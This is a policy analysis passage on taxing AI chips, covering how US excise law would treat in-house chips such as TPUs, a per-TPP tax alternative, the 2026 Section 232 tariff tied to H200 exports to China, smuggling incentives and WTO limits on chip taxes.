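AI developers can also commission chips. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would design its own accelerators and develop them with Broadcom. Anthropic has ordered racks of Google's TPUs directly from Broadcom, so one company can buy the same type of chip that another designs for itself.

### Equal chips, unequal tax

Suppose a cloud company can buy an accelerator with a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000 for $35,000, roughly the speed and price of Nvidia's B200. The company also designs its own chip with the same TPP, about that of Google's TPUv7, and pays its design partner $8,000 for each one. The $8,000 is a made-up figure. For comparison, Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2, which is a slower chip.

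| | Bought chip | In-house chip |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Recorded price | $35,000 | $8,000 |
| Tax of 10 percent | $3,500 | $800 |
| Tax of 10 cents per unit of TPP | $3,600 | $3,600 |

The percentage tax is $2,700 lower on each in-house chip, or $1.35 billion lower on 500,000 chips. If the law taxed only sales by the chip's designer, the in-house chip would not be taxed.

Even without the tax, the company saves $27,000 on each chip by designing its own, before counting the cost of design. The tax adds a tenth to that saving, so it would mainly change the decisions of companies that were close to indifferent between designing and buying. For example, a company that needs 50,000 chips might have to spend $1.4 billion on design and software, or $28,000 per chip. Its own chips would cost $36,000 each in total, so without a tax it would buy from Nvidia at $35,000. If Nvidia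 added the whole 10 percent tax to its price, buying would cost $38,500 and designing would cost $36,800, so the company would design its own and the government would collect $40 million instead of $175 million. The TPP tax would add $3,600 per chip to both options, so the company would keep buying.

Few companies can choose to design their own chips. A university or a startup can't spend $1.4 billion on a chip design, so it would pay the full tax while the largest cloud companies paid less tax for the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

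The lower tax can be justified if the purpose is to take a share of the profit from chip sales. Much of the difference between $35,000 and $8,000 is Nvidia's profit, and there is less profit to tax on a chip that nobody sells. But if the purpose is to slow AI or to charge for harm, the tax on both chips should be the same, because they do the same work.

### Treating own use as a sale

Congress has already dealt with this problem for other goods. Section 4218 of the tax code requires a company that makes or imports a taxable article and uses it to pay tax as if it had sold the article (OpenJurist, *26 USC 4218*). The regulations give the example of a dairy that builds a truck body for its own business. The tax is due when the use begins (eCFR, *Manufacturers and Retailers Excise Taxes*). IBM paid the old business-machine tax on computers it kept for itself. These rules cover the manufacturers'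 excises in one chapter of the code, so they would apply to a chip tax if Congress put it there.

Setting a taxable price is harder because nobody bought the chip. FindLaw's *Internal Revenue Code § 4218* bases the tax on the price at which manufacturers or importers sell "such or similar articles" in the ordinary course of trade. If the company regularly sells the article at wholesale to independent buyers, the regulations use its lowest established wholesale price. Otherwise the IRS sets a constructive price after considering how makers of similar articles sell and price them.

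Google's outside sales might help the IRS less than expected. Under the regulations reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Use by Manufacturer or Importer Considered Sale*, a sale is retail if the buyer intends to use or lease the article, no matter how many it buys. Google's sales to Meta would therefore be retail, as would sales to Oracle if Oracle rented the chips out, so neither would establish a wholesale price.

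If Google did sell TPUs to resellers, the lowest-price rule would let it reduce the tax on chips it kept by discounting the ones it sold. Cutting the wholesale price from $30,000 to $20,000 on a few thousand chips would save Google $1,000 in tax on every chip it kept, or $1 billion on a million chips. Congress would do better to use an average price weighted by sales.

For actual sales, section 4216 lets the IRS substitute a constructive price when the sale is not at arm's length and the price is below the fair market price, according to govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code*. This would stop Google from reducing the tax by having a subsidiary make TPUs and sell them to Google for $8,000 each. Broadcom, however, is an independent company that bargains over its price. The regulations also say that sales under "special arrangements" between manufacturer and buyer are not at arm's length, and the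 IRS might argue that a contract for a custom chip is one. It would still have to show that $8,000 was below the fair market price of a chip that only Google was allowed to buy.

The regulations do add to the price some costs that a customer pays separately, including special tooling. The equivalent for a chip is the set of masks, the plates that carry its pattern. If the masks cost $50 million and Google made 500,000 chips, this would add $100 to the price of each. The tooling rule doesn't mention engineers' salaries, which are a much larger cost.

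### When a cloud company rents out the chip

Section 4217 treats a manufacturer's or importer's lease as a sale. If the company also sells the same model to independent buyers, it owes tax on each rental payment until the total equals the tax on a constructive price. If it doesn't sell that model, it owes tax on every payment. A chip rented continuously for five years at $1 an hour would bring in $43,800, and a 10 percent tax on that rent would be $4,380. That is almost 11 times the $400 tax on Amazon's $4,000 cost of a Trainium2, although part of the rent pays for electricity and the building.

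Most cloud rentals probably aren't leases under the regulations, which define a lease as an exclusive, continuous right to possess or use a particular article. An ordinary cloud customer gets whichever chip is free, so the cloud company would owe tax on its own use instead. A contract that reserved specific machines for one AI developer for several years might qualify as a lease, so a chip tax should state which rule applies.

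### Who counts as the manufacturer

These rules apply to a chip's manufacturer or importer. Four companies may have a claim to be the manufacturer of a custom chip: the one that ordered it, its design partner, the foundry and the packaging company. The leading case is *Polaroid Corporation v. United States* (1956). Polaroid sued for a refund of the $4.24 in tax it had paid on one camera, arguing that the manufacturer was Greist, the company that built its cameras.

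Polaroid lost because it owned the patents, decided how many cameras Greist made, took all of them and barred Greist from selling to anyone else. It also bore the risk of rising production costs. One judge disagreed, in an opinion in Cetient's *Polaroid Corporation v. The United States of America*, and considered Greist the manufacturer "in ordinary language" because it had built the cameras with its own workers and materials.

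In *Rev. Rul. 78-34* (1978), the IRS applied the same test to a company that had designed a pistol and hired another company to make it. Their contract named the second company as the manufacturer liable for the tax, but the IRS ruled that the designer was the manufacturer because it held the patents and controlled the output.

The result changes if the company making the product can sell it to others. In a private ruling, IRS (2021), the IRS decided that a designer of fishing reels was not the manufacturer. The designer's contractor decided how many reels to make and could sell them to anyone, as long as it paid a license fee and left off the designer's branding. Private rulings aren't precedents, but this one follows the reasoning in *Polaroid*.

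If TSMC and Broadcom can sell a TPU only to Google or with its permission, Google is probably the manufacturer and would owe tax on a constructive price when it put the chip to use. If Google let Broadcom sell unbranded TPUs to anyone, Broadcom might become the manufacturer and owe 10 percent of its $8,000 invoice. Google would save up to $2,700 per chip but would have to give its rivals access to its design, which may be worth much more.

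A cloud company might reduce the tax more easily by having a supplier import its chips. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so the taxpayer would usually be the importer, which the regulations define as the real owner rather than a customs broker. If Google owns the TPUs when they enter the country, it owes tax on its own use. If Broadcom owns them on entry and then sells them to Google, the tax might apply only to Broadcom's price. Congress could prevent this by treating the company that controls a chip's design as its importer, regardless of who owns the chip when it enters the country.

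### Five ways to close the gap

The table shows how each remedy would affect the two chips in the example. The rates are set so that the tax on the bought chip is about $3,500.

| Remedy | Bought chip | In-house chip | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 390 percent on the foundry's wafer | $3,510 | $3,510 | Mostly outside US jurisdiction |
| 10 percent of import value | $3,500 | About $800 | Leaves out design work done in the US |
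| 10 percent of a comparable chip's price | $3,500 | $2,150 to $3,500 | Disputes over which chip is comparable |
| 10 percent of cost plus a standard markup | $3,500 | About $3,010 | The right markup differs between companies |
| 10 cents per unit of TPP | $3,600 | $3,600 | The rate needs frequent cuts |

A foundry tax would treat the two chips alike because TSMC supplies wafers for both (the table assumes $900 worth per chip). Collecting at import gives the US government a taxpayer it can reach but doesn't solve the pricing problem. Customs normally starts from what the buyer paid. US law adds the value of design work the buyer supplied only if that work was done abroad, so work by Google's engineers in California would add nothing.

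The range for a comparable price comes from applying other chips' prices per unit of TPP to the in-house chip. The chip would be worth about $21,500 at the rate for AMD's MI300X, $25,800 at the GB300's rate, and $35,000 at the B200's. Google would cite the AMD chip and the IRS would cite the B200. Neither would be obviously wrong, since a chip's value also depends on its memory and software. If a company sells its chips only in complete racks, the regulations allow the IRS to divide the rack's price according to what each part cost to make.

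With a standard markup, the IRS would not need to find a comparable chip. The heavy-truck tax has a similar rule for long-term leases, reproduced by CustomsMobile, which sets the taxable price at what the leasing company paid, plus any parts it added and a presumed percentage markup. If the markup were based on Nvidia's gross margin of 73.4 percent, the IRS would multiply the $8,000 cost by about 3.76 to get $30,100. But Broadcom's invoice already includes Broadcom's profit, so this would count some profit twice. It would also magnify avoidance, because each dollar that Google moved from the chip invoice to a separate engineering contract would lower the taxable price by $3.76.

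A TPP tax needs no constructive price. The existing regulations already work this way for goods taxed by weight or volume, such as tires and gasoline. A company that uses its own goods owes the same tax that a sale would have triggered. The IRS would need only the chip's specifications and the number in use.

Congress could keep the percentage tax for chips sold to independent buyers and tax only the rest by TPP. At 7.1 cents per unit of TPP, which equaled 10 percent of average chip prices at the end of 2025, the in-house chip would owe $2,556. This would cut its tax advantage over the bought chip from $2,700 to $944 without disputes over which chips are comparable. The rule would also have to cover custom chips bought from a design partner such as Broadcom, or companies would avoid it by paying the percentage tax on the partner's price. The rate would have to be based on recent average prices.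 At 7.1 cents, an in-house chip as fast as Nvidia's Rubin would owe $9,940, while a purchased Rubin would owe $5,500, so the tax would encourage companies to buy from Nvidia.

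## The US tariff on AI chips and its link to export controls

The 25 percent tariff that the United States has charged on some AI chips since January 2026 does nearly the opposite of the excise described so far. It exempts the chips that American data centers use, which an excise with refunds for exports would tax, and falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. The tariff grew out of the Trump administration's efforts to take a share of Nvidia's revenue from sales to China.

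### From a share of revenue to an import duty

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating semiconductor imports under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict or tax imports that threaten national security. That month, the government also told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. The two actions had little to do with each other at first, because the investigation covered imports and the license covered exports.

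In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from Chinese sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in return for export licenses. No act of Congress authorized the arrangement, and Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation either. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia's sales of it were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, 15 percent of which is about $7.5 million.

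On December 8, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if 25 percent went to the United States. This was a much bigger concession, because the H200's total processing performance (TPP) is more than six times the H20's. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably one reason the 25 percent became an import duty.

The Section 232 investigation supplied the legal basis for the tariff. The Commerce Department sent Trump its report on December 22. He signed Proclamation 11002 on January 14, within days of the Bureau of Industry and Security issuing a rule that allowed H200 exports to China case by case.

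### The clauses of Proclamation 11002

The White House proclamation begins with the Commerce Department's findings that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs, and that this dependence threatens national security. Under the first two clauses, trade negotiations with other countries continue, a progress report is due within 90 days, and "significant tariffs" on chips, chipmaking equipment and products containing chips may follow.

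Clause 3 sets a tariff of 25 percent of the goods' value from January 15, 2026, with no end date. It applies only to chips in the narrow performance bands around the H200 and AMD's MI325X, and to certain products containing them. The clause then exempts imports for these uses:

- data centers in the United States
- repairs and replacements made in the United States
- research and development in the United States
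- startups
- consumer products outside data centers
- civilian industrial uses outside data centers
- the American public sector

The commerce secretary can also exempt any other use that strengthens the American technology supply chain or the domestic manufacture of products made with chips. Few American users seem likely to owe the tariff. A bank that put an H200 in an office server room might owe it if the room didn't count as a data center. A dealer that imported chips before finding a customer might also have trouble showing an exempt use.

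Clause 4 requires the secretary to decide whether importers must certify how they will use the chips. The proclamation itself doesn't specify what evidence an importer needs, or who owes the tariff if a company imports a chip for an American data center and sells it abroad a year later.

If an importer pays this tariff on a chip, Clause 5 exempts the chip from other Section 232 tariffs, the "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2025, and the tariffs that Trump tied to drugs and the borders.

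The Chinese arrangement depends on Clause 6. Under American customs law, a company that imports goods and later exports them normally gets back 99 percent of the duty, a refund called drawback. Clause 6 rules out this refund, so the government keeps the whole tariff after the chip leaves the country.

Clause 8 deals with foreign trade zones, which are sites on American soil that customs law treats as outside the country for duty purposes. A company can store goods or build products in a zone and pay duty only when they enter the American market. It can often choose to pay the rate on the finished product instead of the rate on the parts. Clause 8 removes that choice by requiring "privileged foreign status", which fixes a chip's tariff classification when it enters the zone. An assembler therefore can't avoid the tariff by building the chip into another product before it leaves the zone.

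But clause 8 imposes the tariff when a chip leaves the zone for the American market. Under the proclamation's wording, the tariff would apparently not apply to a chip that went from the zone straight to a buyer in China. The government could close this gap by making normal customs entry a condition of the export license.

The remaining clauses are mostly administrative, but Clause 9 required the Commerce Department to update the president by July 1 on the market for chips used in American data centers, so that the president could consider changing the tariff.

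### How an import duty became a charge on exports

TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan, and the shortest route to a Chinese data center runs through Asian assemblers, so Nvidia's chips for China would not normally enter the United States. American export controls still apply to these chips because they cover foreign-made chips that rely on American technology, but a tariff would apply only if the chips were imported into the United States.

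The January export rule solved this by requiring testing in an American laboratory. Officials said in December that the chips would come to the United States for a security review and that the 25 percent tariff would be collected on arrival. Testing for a Chinese customer isn't one of the exempt uses, and clause 6 blocks the refund. The importer therefore pays a charge that is legally an ordinary import duty but applies because the chip is going to China.

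The table shows the tariff that would apply to an accelerator with a customs value of $30,000, by model and destination.

| Accelerator and route | Tariff | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| H200 from Taiwan to a US data center | None | Exempt use |
| H200 from Taiwan to the US for testing, then to China | $7,500 | No exemption or refund |
| H200 from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia | None | Never enters the US |
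| B200 from Taiwan to a US buyer | None | Too fast for the tariff's bands |
| H200 made and packaged in the US, then sold to China | None | Not an import |

The last row is hypothetical, but it shows how much the charge depends on manufacturing in Taiwan. If TSMC made and packaged the H200 in Arizona, Nvidia could export it without owing the 25 percent import duty.

The tariff may also take less than 25 percent of what the Chinese customer pays, because it is charged on the chip's value at customs. If Nvidia imported a chip at a declared value of $20,000 and sold it to a Chinese company for $30,000, the tariff would be $5,000, or about 17 percent of the sale price. Customs officials would have to decide which price to use, much as the IRS would for chips that cloud companies design for themselves.

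The security argument for the tariff is also odd. Section 232 is about imports that leave the country dependent on foreign suppliers. An H200 that spends a few days in an American laboratory before going to China doesn't add to that dependence, while the chips that American data centers depend on enter tariff-free. The proclamation justifies this by treating imports as a threat only when they don't help build up the American supply chain.

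### What the tariff has taxed

Importers paid almost none of the tariff on the $143.2 billion of computers that Hsiao counted entering the United States in the first half of 2026. The full 25 percent would have been $35.8 billion.

Hsiao attributes this to the exemption for data centers, but the performance bands matter at least as much. Nvidia's B200 and later accelerators perform above the bands the tariff covers, and by 2026 they made up most of what American data centers were buying. If Trump had removed the data center exemption in June and changed nothing else, importers would have started paying the tariff on H200s and MI325Xs but not on the newest servers.

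Sales to China give a better idea of what the tariff could raise. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026 (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Chinese coverage, including Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), identifies them as H200s. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips.

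If all of these chips entered the United States at their sale price, the tariff on them was $600 million. That figure is calculated from sales, not payment records. The tariff would be less if customs values were lower, and some of the chips may have entered the country in an earlier quarter. Customs receipts for the tariff's own category would show how much was collected, whereas total customs revenue from chips and computers also includes several other tariffs.

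The $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported for the same quarter. A tariff on all of that revenue would have a base almost 45 times as large.

On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. The United States still allowed the exports and the tariff remained in force, but most of the sales it was designed to tax had ended. Any tax on one product going to one country carries this risk, because the American government, the Chinese government or the seller can each end the revenue.

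### Plans for a wider tariff

The January tariff was the first of two phases recommended by the Commerce Department. The second would be a broader tariff on semiconductors at a significant rate, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production.

The update on data center chips was due on July 1. According to The Next Web, the government had still not published it in late August, and companies planning data centers had to guess whether their exemption would last. The proclamation only required the department to report to the president, so officials may have finished the update and kept it private. The exemption's defenders included the CCIA, which estimated in June that losing it would cost about $90 billion a year.

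Politico published the first detailed account of the second phase on August 27, citing eight unnamed sources. One plan would extend the tariff to products made with chips, including laptops, game consoles and data center servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. Commerce officials had said privately that January's exemptions might not continue. They were also discussing phasing in the tariff, and the sources warned that the plans could still change.

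Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a quota that would let each company import chips duty-free up to an amount based on the production it had promised in the United States. The company would pay the tariff on anything beyond that. Asked on television on September 2 whether relief would depend on American investment, Lutnick said, "It's exactly right," according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). He compared the plan to the administration's treatment of drug companies, which had received tariff relief for manufacturing in the United States.

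The trade agreement that the United States and Taiwan announced in January shows how such a quota could work. While a Taiwanese company is building an American chip plant, it can import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 tariffs. After the plant opens, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. If the plant is designed to process 100,000 wafers a year, the company can import the equivalent of 250,000 during construction. Once the plant is running at full capacity, the company can import 150,000 in addition to the 100,000 it makes there, so its tariff-free supply to the American market stays at 250,000.

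A quota of this kind belongs to the company that owns the factory, which usually isn't the company importing the accelerator. TSMC would earn the quota, Nvidia would own the design, and Foxconn or a cloud company might import the finished server from Mexico. Customs would have to know whose quota each chip in the server used. If TSMC could choose which customers got the duty-free chips, the quota would also give TSMC something valuable to sell.

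The quota would reduce revenue more than it would reduce the tax on additional imports. Suppose a company imports 1.5 million accelerators at $35,000 each, and its quota exempts 1 million of them from the tariff. At a 25 percent rate, it pays $8,750 on each of the other 500,000, or about $4.4 billion in total. That averages about $2,900 across all 1.5 million chips, but the company would still pay $8,750 on the next chip it imports.

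No second phase appears to have taken effect by early December. On December 4, at the groundbreaking for an expansion of TSMC's Arizona site, Trump warned that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). A 300 percent tariff on a $35,000 accelerator would be $105,000, but such a large threat is weak evidence of the eventual rate.

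Lee also reports that the US Trade Representative proposed considering extra duties of up to 25 percent on South Korean products, partly because two Korean companies sell more than 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. But 안 (2026) explains in the Korean newspaper *ETNews* that the proposal leaves out semiconductors because Section 232 already covers them. The January tariff doesn't apply to memory chips, so for now the Korean chipmakers avoid both, though they could quickly lose that exemption if the second phase covers memory.

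The design of an excise would have to account for whatever the administration decides about the tariff. An importer that owed both a 25 percent tariff and a 10 percent excise on a $35,000 accelerator would pay $8,750 in tariff and $3,500 in excise. If the excise applied to the price including the tariff, it would rise to $4,375, and the two taxes together would come to 37.5 percent of the original price. A manufacturer in Arizona would owe only the excise. Congress could let importers subtract the tariff from the excise, but the penalty on imports would then be smaller than the tariff's supporters want.

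### One set of chips, two sets of records

The tariff and the export controls rely on the same performance figures, so a company that has worked out a chip's status under one has done most of the analysis needed for the other. A chip excise could also draw on the records that exporters increasingly have to keep of who bought each chip.

On November 16 the Bureau of Industry and Security made those records more detailed. Its new rule requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Exporters also need licenses to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick considered the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with sales already under way had 90 days to get the licenses.

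Tax records could help export officials in return. A company claiming a refund on exported accelerators would have to prove that it had shipped them, and officials could check each claim against an export license. A claim without a matching license would point to a false claim or an illegal export. Congress would probably have to authorize this data sharing, because federal law restricts what taxpayer information the IRS can give other agencies.

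The help would be limited, though, because Nvidia can sell a chip made in Taiwan to a company in Singapore without the chip entering the United States. An American excise would produce no record of such sales, which are the ones that worry export officials most.

The controls also try to restrict more than physical shipments, since Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centers. The bureau said it wrote the November rule to stop companies from getting around the controls this way, as CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports. The 25 percent tariff had given Chinese companies another reason to rent. A company that bought an H200 through the United States might pay some or all of the $7,500 tariff, but no tariff had been due on the same model rented in Malaysia.

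### A government paid for the sales it restricts

The China arrangements give the government a financial reason to approve exports that it would otherwise consider too dangerous. If officials decide that a batch of 10,000 H200s might help China's military, blocking the sale would cost the Treasury up to $75 million. Officials could also approve a shipment for the money and tighten other controls to compensate.

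The tariff raises too little to matter much to the federal budget. Even if Nvidia had kept selling China $2.4 billion of chips every quarter, the tariff would have brought in about $2.4 billion a year, or roughly a twentieth of 1 percent of federal revenue. Its appeal may be more political than fiscal, because the payment is visible. Trump cited the 25 percent payment as part of the reason for allowing the sales, which implies that it made up for some of the risk.

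The tariff could correct a harm only in a loose sense. If H200s in China create a military danger, a tariff of $7,500 per chip reduces it only if the price discourages buyers. A tax meant to correct a harm needs a rate based on the damage, and neither the 15 percent nor the 25 percent rate came with a published estimate of that damage.

Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the sales more directly at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3. She said that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had put national security at risk to raise the company's profits, and asked why the government had allowed it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her question is more awkward for the government because it was collecting a share of the sales through the tariff.

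A domestic excise that taxed only accelerators used in the United States, with refunds on exports, would instead give the government a financial reason to support export controls. It would earn $3,500 on a $35,000 chip that stayed in the country and nothing on one that went to China. The government would also have a financial interest in the growth of American data centers, which would be a problem for anyone who wanted the tax to slow AI down.

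Export controls can also work against the tariff's aim of bringing factories to the United States. Solidigm, a subsidiary of the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, planned to spend about $45 billion on two memory plants in New York. SK Hynix expected its factory in Dalian, China, to help pay for them, but according to Lee it struggled to get American permission to send more chipmaking equipment there. Solidigm has now dropped the project. A tariff quota based on promised American production would be worth less to companies whose plans depend on export licenses the US government may refuse.

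### Smuggling and the December testimony

Nobody knows how many AI chips reach China illegally. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did so in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle estimate for the year is larger than the roughly 80,000 chips Nvidia sold under license in the quarter for which such sales are best documented.

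Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China in this way. At the December 3 hearing, Huang said for the first time in public that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also told senators that Nvidia had concerns about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

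Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made deals worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. If even a fifth of them did, their value would match Nvidia's licensed Chinese sales in the quarter that ended in October, but the public evidence doesn't establish what share went there.

Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and was improving its safeguards (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He said Nvidia sells chips to computer makers and can't control everything that happens to the chips afterward. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) quotes him as calling the supply chain "very complicated". This matters for a chip tax that relies on designers' sales records, because Nvidia's records are good evidence of a chip's first buyer but may be poor evidence of its location two years later.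 The committee expects to question Lutnick on December 17 and has authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't appear.

A tax affects smuggling by changing the difference between what a chip costs where it is legal and what a buyer in China will pay. Whether this makes smuggling more or less profitable depends on which chips the tax covers.

The 25 percent tariff probably makes smuggling H200s more attractive. If the H200 costs $30,000 everywhere before tax and Nvidia passes on the whole tariff, licensed Chinese customers pay $37,500. A smuggler who buys the chip elsewhere for $30,000 can undercut that price and still have up to $7,500 to cover costs and profit. Without the tariff, a licensed customer would have little reason to deal with a smuggler. The effect is smaller if Nvidia absorbs part of the tariff, and it doesn't apply to customers who can't get licensed chips.

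Nvidia can't legally sell the B200 and newer accelerators to China, so for these chips the ban creates the smuggler's profit and the tariff has no direct effect. If a B200 costs $35,000 abroad and a Chinese buyer will pay $50,000, the gap is $15,000. A US excise that exempted exports wouldn't change the price abroad or the gap. A smuggler who bought in the United States would pay the excise, and a 10 percent tax would cut the gap to $11,500. That might move some illegal purchases to other countries, but it is unlikely to prevent many.

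The excise would also create a reason to smuggle chips into the United States. A company could save $3,500 by importing an accelerator without declaring it, or by claiming a refund for an export that never left. This is less than a quarter of the $15,000 gap in the example, and the likely buyers are large companies with audited accounts and data centers that are difficult to hide. But a 100 percent tax would be $35,000 per chip, so the gain from evading it would be more than twice the gain from smuggling the same chip to China.

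## Limits set by trade agreements and the US Constitution

World trade law limits tariffs and excises on accelerators differently, even if customs officers collect both at import. A government may charge a tariff only up to the maximum it has promised other countries, but it may set an internal tax, such as an excise, at any rate as long as it taxes imports no more than domestic goods.

### Tariffs and internal taxes

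Both rules come from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the central treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Each member has a list of maximum tariffs, called bound rates. According to *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1986), Article II exempts imports from customs duties above the bound rate and generally from new "duties or charges of any kind" on importation. A government therefore can't avoid a bound rate by calling its tariff a fee.

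The American bound tariff rate on AI chips is zero. The United States and 13 other governments backed the Information Technology Agreement in the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996), which required participants to phase out duties on computers, computer parts and integrated circuits by 2000. The agreement now has 81 participants, which account for about 97 percent of world trade in these products, according to *World Trade Organization (WTO) Information Technology Agreement (ITA)*. Participants must apply the zero rate to imports from every WTO member, including those that never joined the agreement.

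The January 2026 tariff applies to goods in customs categories 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection. All three are on the agreement's zero-duty list, so the whole $7,500 tariff on a $30,000 H200 is above the bound rate. The United States could argue that the 1996 agreement was not written with AI accelerators in mind, but the European Union lost a similar case in 2010 over its duties on flat-panel displays and other products that had changed a great deal since the agreement.

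### Three designs

The table compares three ways to charge 10 percent on an imported accelerator that costs $35,000.

| Design | Imported chip | Identical US-made chip | Position under GATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import-only charge | $3,500 | None | Exceeds the bound rate of zero |
| Excise on all chips | $3,500 | $3,500 | Allowed |
| Excise at half rate for US-made chips | $3,500 | $1,750 | Violates equal treatment |

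The excise on all chips is the easiest to defend because it is the only one that needs no exception to the rules. Article II allows a charge on imports equivalent to an internal tax, and Article III requires only that imports be taxed no more than "like" domestic products. Under a note to Article III, an internal tax remains one even if the government collects it from importers at the border. The tax should also be on the product rather than, say, the producer's income. A GATT working party agreed in *Border Tax Adjustments* that taxes levied directly on products qualify, as a chip excise clearly is.

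The Climate Leadership Council's *Carbon Import Fees and the WTO* similarly concludes that an explicit domestic carbon tax is the easiest kind to apply to imports, and that a fee on imports with no matching domestic tax might need an exception.

The excise can also cover accelerators inside imported servers. Article II allows a charge for "an article from which the imported product has been manufactured", and *Carbon Border Adjustments* (2019) argues that governments can adjust for taxes on inputs. In the 1980s, the United States taxed certain chemicals, along with imported substances made from them, to pay for cleaning up toxic waste. A GATT panel upheld the tax on the imported substances in 1987 because it matched the tax on the chemicals used to make them. The same panel ruled against taxing imported oil at 11.7 cents a barrel when domestic oil was taxed at 8.2 cents, so even a slightly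 higher tax on imports can break the rules.

A badly designed excise could accidentally tax imports more than domestic products, as in the earlier example of a server that owed $5,560 per accelerator if imported but only $3,500 if built in Texas. The United States challenged Indian charges of this kind, which India defended as equivalent to internal taxes such as state alcohol excises and sales taxes (*Appellate Body Report India Additional and Extra-Additional Duties on Imports*). In 2008, the WTO's appeal judges rejected this defense to the extent that the charges on imports exceeded those internal taxes. A tax per unit of total processing performance (TPP) would avoid the problem.

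The threshold for taxable chips could also discriminate against imports without mentioning where chips are made. Shadikhodjaev (2008) explains that the test for a discriminatory tax considers, among other things, whether the products are alike and whether the tax protects domestic producers. Chile lost a case over a tax on spirits that rose from 27 percent to 47 percent between 35 and 39 percent alcohol. About three-quarters of Chilean production was in the lowest band, while about 95 percent of competing imports were in the highest. A total processing performance (TPP) threshold set just above the chips made in Arizona and just below competing chips from Taiwan would invite the same complaint. A threshold between gaming cards and data-center accelerators would be much safer.

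Congress could help American factories by taxing all chips equally and then paying the factories a subsidy. Article III of the GATT allows subsidies that go only to domestic producers, even when the tax funds them. In a 1997 case about Canadian magazines, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that this exception covers only actual government spending. Congress would therefore have to collect $3,500 on a US-made chip and pay back $1,750, rather than charge $1,750 in the first place.

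This distinction makes little economic difference. The IMF notes that a tariff is equivalent to a tax on domestic consumption plus a subsidy for domestic production. A $3,500 excise on every chip, combined with a $3,500 payment to the maker of each US-made chip, therefore has the same effect as a $3,500 tariff. But the subsidy would be visible in the budget, and another country that challenged it under WTO rules would generally have to prove that it had caused harm.

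A lower excise on chips from allies would probably violate Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which requires a government that favors one country's goods to treat the same goods from every other WTO member equally well. The tariff-free quotas promised to Taiwanese companies would probably violate it too.

### The national-security exception

The United States defends Section 232 tariffs under Article XXI, which lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security. The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or come during a war or another "emergency in international relations". For years, American officials argued that only the country taking the action could judge whether it qualified.

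In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the US national security defense of the tariffs President Trump imposed in 2018 under Section 232, which were 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged the tariffs. The panels found that they exceeded US bound rates and that the global glut of steel and aluminum behind them was not an emergency in international relations. The US government said the rulings would not lead it to remove the tariffs.

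The security case for a chip tariff is somewhat stronger than the case for a metal tariff. The White House proclamation notes that radar, missiles and drones depend on chips, and military rivalry between the United States and China is closer to an international emergency than a glut of metal is. But most accelerators come from Taiwan, a friendly supplier, and go into commercial data centers. Extending the tariff to laptops and game consoles would be even harder to justify.

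The United States appealed the metal rulings in January 2023, knowing that nobody could hear the appeals. The WTO's Appellate Body needs three judges for each case, and it has had too few since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. It still appears to be unable to hear appeals. WTO members can't adopt a panel ruling while an appeal is pending, so the countries that won have no WTO authorization to retaliate.

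A WTO complaint is a weak threat to an American chip tariff. It is a stronger threat to the European Union, China and Japan, which have joined a substitute appeal system for disputes among themselves. A European charge on only imported chips, for example, could lead to a binding ruling. Countries can also retaliate without WTO permission. In June 2018, the European Union put duties on American whiskey and motorcycles less than a month after US steel and aluminum tariffs took effect on its exports. An excise that applies equally to domestic and imported chips gives trading partners less reason to retaliate, even if WTO rulings can't be enforced.

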